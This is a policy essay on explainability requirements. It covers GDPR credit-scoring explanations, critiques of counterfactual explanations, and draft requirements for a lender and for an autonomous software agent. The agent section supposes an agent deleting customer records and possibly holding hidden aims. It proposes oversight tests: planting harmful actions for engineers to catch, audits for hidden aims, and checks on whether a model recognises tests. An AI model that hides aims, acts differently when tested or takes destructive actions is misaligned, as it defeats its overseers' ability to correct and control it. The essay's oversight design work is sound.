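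Górski describes the result as a "regulatory fiction". He argues that explanation methods mainly help engineers improve their models. Lawyers who saw the methods' output found it alien to the way they work. Before the 2025 judgment, courts in Amsterdam and Austria had accepted the general weights of a model's factors as an explanation. An applicant might then learn that income generally counts for half of the score, even though her credit history had decided her case.

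He instead wants lenders to give a justification that sets out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and argues from them to the decision. He thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score it bought, in the same way that a Polish judge who consults an expert can't justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided.

A justification of this kind would be easier to argue with than a list of weights. However, a bank could write a persuasive one that had nothing to do with its model, a danger Babic and Cohen illustrated with their two pilots. The European judgment guards against this by requiring the principles "actually applied". A good rule would require both the justification and a test of whether the model's output depends on the facts the justification cites.

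*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common explanation methods can't show that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose the richer applicant in the two-unit network learns that another missed payment would raise his score. This conflicts with common sense, and if common sense is right, the network is wrong somewhere near his case, though it may still be right about him. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so a lender could accept his point and still refuse to change its decision.

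They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- **Equally good models disagree.** The lender trains many models by the same process, varying only choices for which it has no strong reason. If 70 of 100 refuse an applicant and 30 approve her, a model picked at random from that process has at least a 30% chance of deciding her case wrongly, because either the 70 or the 30 must be mistaken.
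- **The lender used wrong data.** The applicant shows that her record contains an error, and re-running the model with the correct data reverses the result.
- **The lender ignored something important.** The applicant supplies a fact that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job.

The first kind gives the estimated chance of an error in the model's judgement of the applicant's data, but doesn't show whether she would repay. It also costs the lender more, because the lender has to train extra models that meet the same standards. The other two require little or no technical explanation, though the lender has to let applicants see their data, try alternative inputs and send in new evidence.

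Counterfactuals have a further weakness for someone who suspects discrimination. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the changes useful for contesting a decision are mostly ones a person can't make, such as being of another race, so a lender that reports only achievable changes will leave them out. Checking each protected trait separately is not enough either. A model might refuse a woman who is not white, and still refuse her if only her race or only her sex were different, but approve her if both were. With five traits, each with one alternative, there are 31 combinations to check. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model.

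The company can also pick a counterfactual that makes it look good. In *Explaining Credit Scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer regret that the European judgment relies on this kind of explanation while denying applicants the formula, because outside experts could have used the formula to check the lender's explanation. They propose a neutral public body that inspects the model and writes the explanations itself.

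The best reply to these critics is that they are mostly describing companies that break the law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises the European right as a right to an account of how a person's data produced the result, good enough for that person to check and contest it. An explanation that leaves an applicant unable to do either is illegal, even if it is technically correct. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves say the GDPR arguably already gives people access to all three kinds of evidence they discuss.

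That reply is sound in principle, but CK was still trying to find out what explanation the agency had to give her more than five years after a court ruled in her favour in October 2019. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for so long. The law therefore needs an inspector who tests explanations without waiting for someone to sue.

These critics want evidence that the applicant can use, and a rule-maker can require that directly. None of them thinks that full interpretability would help her. Górski writes that even the source code, weights and training data would not give her knowledge she could act on.

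### Seven steps for writing a requirement

Researchers often study explanations without first saying what an explanation is for. *Position* (2026) used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. A legislator who asks only for "explainable AI" leaves the company to choose the aim, and it will probably choose one that its existing software already meets.

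A requirement should settle seven things, in this order:

1. **Purpose:** what somebody should be able to do once they have the explanation.
2. **Recipient:** who receives it, and how much technical knowledge the company may assume.
3. **Content:** which facts it must include, and which it may leave out.
4. **Test of faithfulness:** how an inspector will check that it is true of the model, and how many failures are too many.
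5. **Test of usefulness:** how the company will show that recipients do better with it than without it.
6. **Other evidence:** which trials, records and comparisons the company must supply as well.
7. **Fallback:** what the company must do if it can't give the explanation, or if the explanation fails a test.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) sorts the AI Act's duties by who receives an explanation and what it explains. It then records whether each duty makes faithfulness, complexity and robustness (roughly, that similar cases get similar explanations) mandatory, desirable or unspecified. A drafter can use the same grid to find where a requirement's wording leaves a company free to decide for itself.

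In the dispute over full interpretability, the most important part of a legal requirement is what happens when a system can't meet it, because that determines whether the law is a ban. If the law doesn't specify this, companies will offer whatever they have and call it an explanation.

### Where a readable model should be compulsory

Some organisations can avoid most of the difficulty by using a model that is interpretable by design. The law should require such a model where an organisation makes important decisions about individuals from a modest number of meaningful facts, unless an opaque model is clearly more accurate. The organisation should have to prove that it is, because the organisation has the data and decides how much effort goes into finding a good interpretable model.

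"Clearly more accurate" needs a numerical margin. Suppose the lender tests both kinds of model on the same 10,000 recent applicants, and the models disagree about 600 of them. The opaque model is right about 330 of those and the readable one about 270, so the opaque model is 0.6 percentage points more accurate overall. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in fifty, so the advantage is probably real. A rule that set the margin at one percentage point would still require the readable model, which would make about 120 more mistakes a year in 20,000 applications. A legislature is better placed than the lender to decide whether reasons that applicants can check are worth that many mistakes.

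For sentencing and bail, the margin should be wider or the duty should be absolute. A person's liberty is at stake, and the short list of rules that matched the COMPAS score suggests that courts would lose little accuracy. The duty should not cover software agents or models that analyse mammograms, because nobody has a readable model that does either job nearly as well.

### The requirement for the lender

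The lender's requirement assumes that it uses the readable formula.

1. **Purpose.** Refused applicants must be able to find mistakes in their data, challenge the reasons and learn what would change the result.
2. **Recipient.** The applicant receives the explanation in plain language and may pass it to an adviser. The regulator receives the model and the records used to build it.
3. **Content.** The lender must state every input it used and where each came from, the formula and pass mark, and each single change that would have reversed the refusal. It must say why each input bears on repayment, warn about changes that tend to come together, and state how long it will honour its advice.
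4. **Test of faithfulness.** Each year an inspector picks 300 refusals at random, makes the changes described in each letter and re-runs the model. Every change must produce an approval.
5. **Test of usefulness.** The lender gives volunteers mock files and refusal letters, some based on a wrong record. More of them must find the error than in a group whose letters list only the principal reasons.
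6. **Other evidence.** The lender must report refusal rates by group, and lend to a small random sample of applicants it would have refused, to learn how many repay.
7. **Fallback.** If the lender can't explain a refusal, a loan officer who has not seen the score must decide the case afresh and give their own reasons. If a letter fails the inspector's test, the lender must stop automatic refusals until it has found the cause.

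If all 300 letters pass, the inspector has good evidence that fewer than 1% of the lender's letters are false. If the lender uses a readable formula, every letter should pass, so even one failure suggests a fault in the software or the records.

The applicant who scored −0.5 would see the three inputs the lender used and, for each, the single change that would have got her the loan. If one of the missed payments is a mistake, she would know that correcting it is enough.

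The lender may object that this gives away its formula. Langenbucher and Bauer say that explanations of single decisions usually don't let anyone reconstruct a scoring system, and this is true of a large network. But if a formula only adds up its inputs, those three changes reveal the whole rule, because each one shows how much its input counts relative to the others. A regulator that wants applicants to have exact reasons should accept that a simple scoring formula can't stay secret. The lender can still protect the data and research it used to choose the formula.

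If the lender proves that it needs an opaque model, the third clause has to change. The lender would replace the formula with a service that lets each applicant try a set number of alternative inputs, as Huang and Grote suggest, and the regulator would fix the method for choosing the counterfactuals. The inspector's test would stay the same but matter much more, because the letters would come from a separate program that might describe the model incorrectly.

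### The requirement for the software agent

None of the explanation rights described above covers the agent's repairs. The company that runs the agent can write the requirement into its contract with the developer, and a legislature could enact the same clauses.

1. **Purpose.** An engineer must be able to stop a harmful action, investigators must be able to find the cause of an accident, and auditors must be able to look for hidden aims.
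2. **Recipient.** The supervising engineer gets a short notice before each risky action. Investigators get the full record of the job. Auditors get access to the model, and to its training data under a duty of secrecy.
3. **Content.** The notice must say what the action will change, whether anyone can undo it and which instruction it serves. The record must include every command, every file the agent read and its written reasoning. Nobody has to explain how the whole model works.
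4. **Test of faithfulness.** After an accident, engineers restore the system in an isolated copy and run the job 20 times with the suspected cause and 20 times without it. They may report it as a cause only if the difference is too large to be due to chance.
5. **Test of usefulness.** The company slips 100 harmful proposals into the engineers' normal work, in an isolated copy of the system, and the engineers must stop at least 95. The auditors must report how many planted aims they found in comparable models, and how many they missed.
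6. **Other evidence.** The developer must supply test results, an assessment of whether the model recognises tests, and its record of accidents. It must not reward or penalise the content of the agent's written reasoning during training.
7. **Fallback.** If investigators can't find the cause of a serious accident, the agent loses permission for that kind of action. It may continue with work that engineers approve beforehand and can easily undo.

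For the fourth clause, investigators need a way to find possible causes. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) adapts counterfactual explanations to text-generating systems by looking for small changes to the input that alter the output. Suppose the agent deletes the customer records in 18 of 20 runs with an old instruction file present, and in 3 of 20 without it. The engineers can remove the file and expect fewer deletions, though the three deletions without it show that the file is not the only cause.

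Engineers who stop exactly 95 of 100 planted actions would meet the 95% standard in the fifth clause, but their true rate could be as low as about 89%. At that rate they would miss about one harmful payment in ten, so large transfers would need a second approval or a limit that the agent can't change.

Supporters of full interpretability will object most strongly to the last clause. They can argue that the company should switch the agent off, because if nobody knows why it destroyed the records, nobody knows what else it might do. That is right if the accident suggests a hidden aim, which could affect other kinds of action too. If it looks like an ordinary mistake, the company can limit the harm by removing the permission and keeping an engineer's approval on everything else. The contract should specify who decides which kind of accident it was, and the decision should not belong to the team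 that depends on the agent to meet its deadlines.

Permissions earned under this requirement should lapse when the developer changes the model.

### Pragmatic thresholds and high-stakes exceptions

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues similarly favour allowing deployment on pragmatic thresholds, provided somebody defines them rigorously, with exceptions for high-stakes domains. This is a sensible position for people who want much more interpretability research, because it doesn't make the use of AI depend on a complete explanation that may never come.

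A threshold is rigorous only if two inspectors applying it separately would reach the same answer. "The developer shall adequately understand the model" fails this test. "Engineers stop at least 95 of 100 planted harmful actions" passes it, provided the rule also specifies who writes the harmful actions and keeps them secret from the developer. The survey also cites recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can reproduce and that evidence could disprove. A regulator should ask the same of any explanation it accepts as evidence.

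The exceptions are harder to write, because the domain a system works in is a crude measure of what is at stake. An agent at a bank may only correct spelling on a website, while an agent at a small games company may have access to thousands of customers' card details. The two requirements above therefore depend on what a system can do to people and whether anyone can undo it.

For lending and sentencing, an exception can require a readable model, because readable models exist. For an agent that could move large sums unsupervised, an exception can only be a ban on that use. A legislature may reasonably choose a ban while the evidence about hidden aims is so weak, but the law should name the forbidden action. A company would then know that it may still use the agent to find a fault in its payment system, as long as an engineer approves every transfer.
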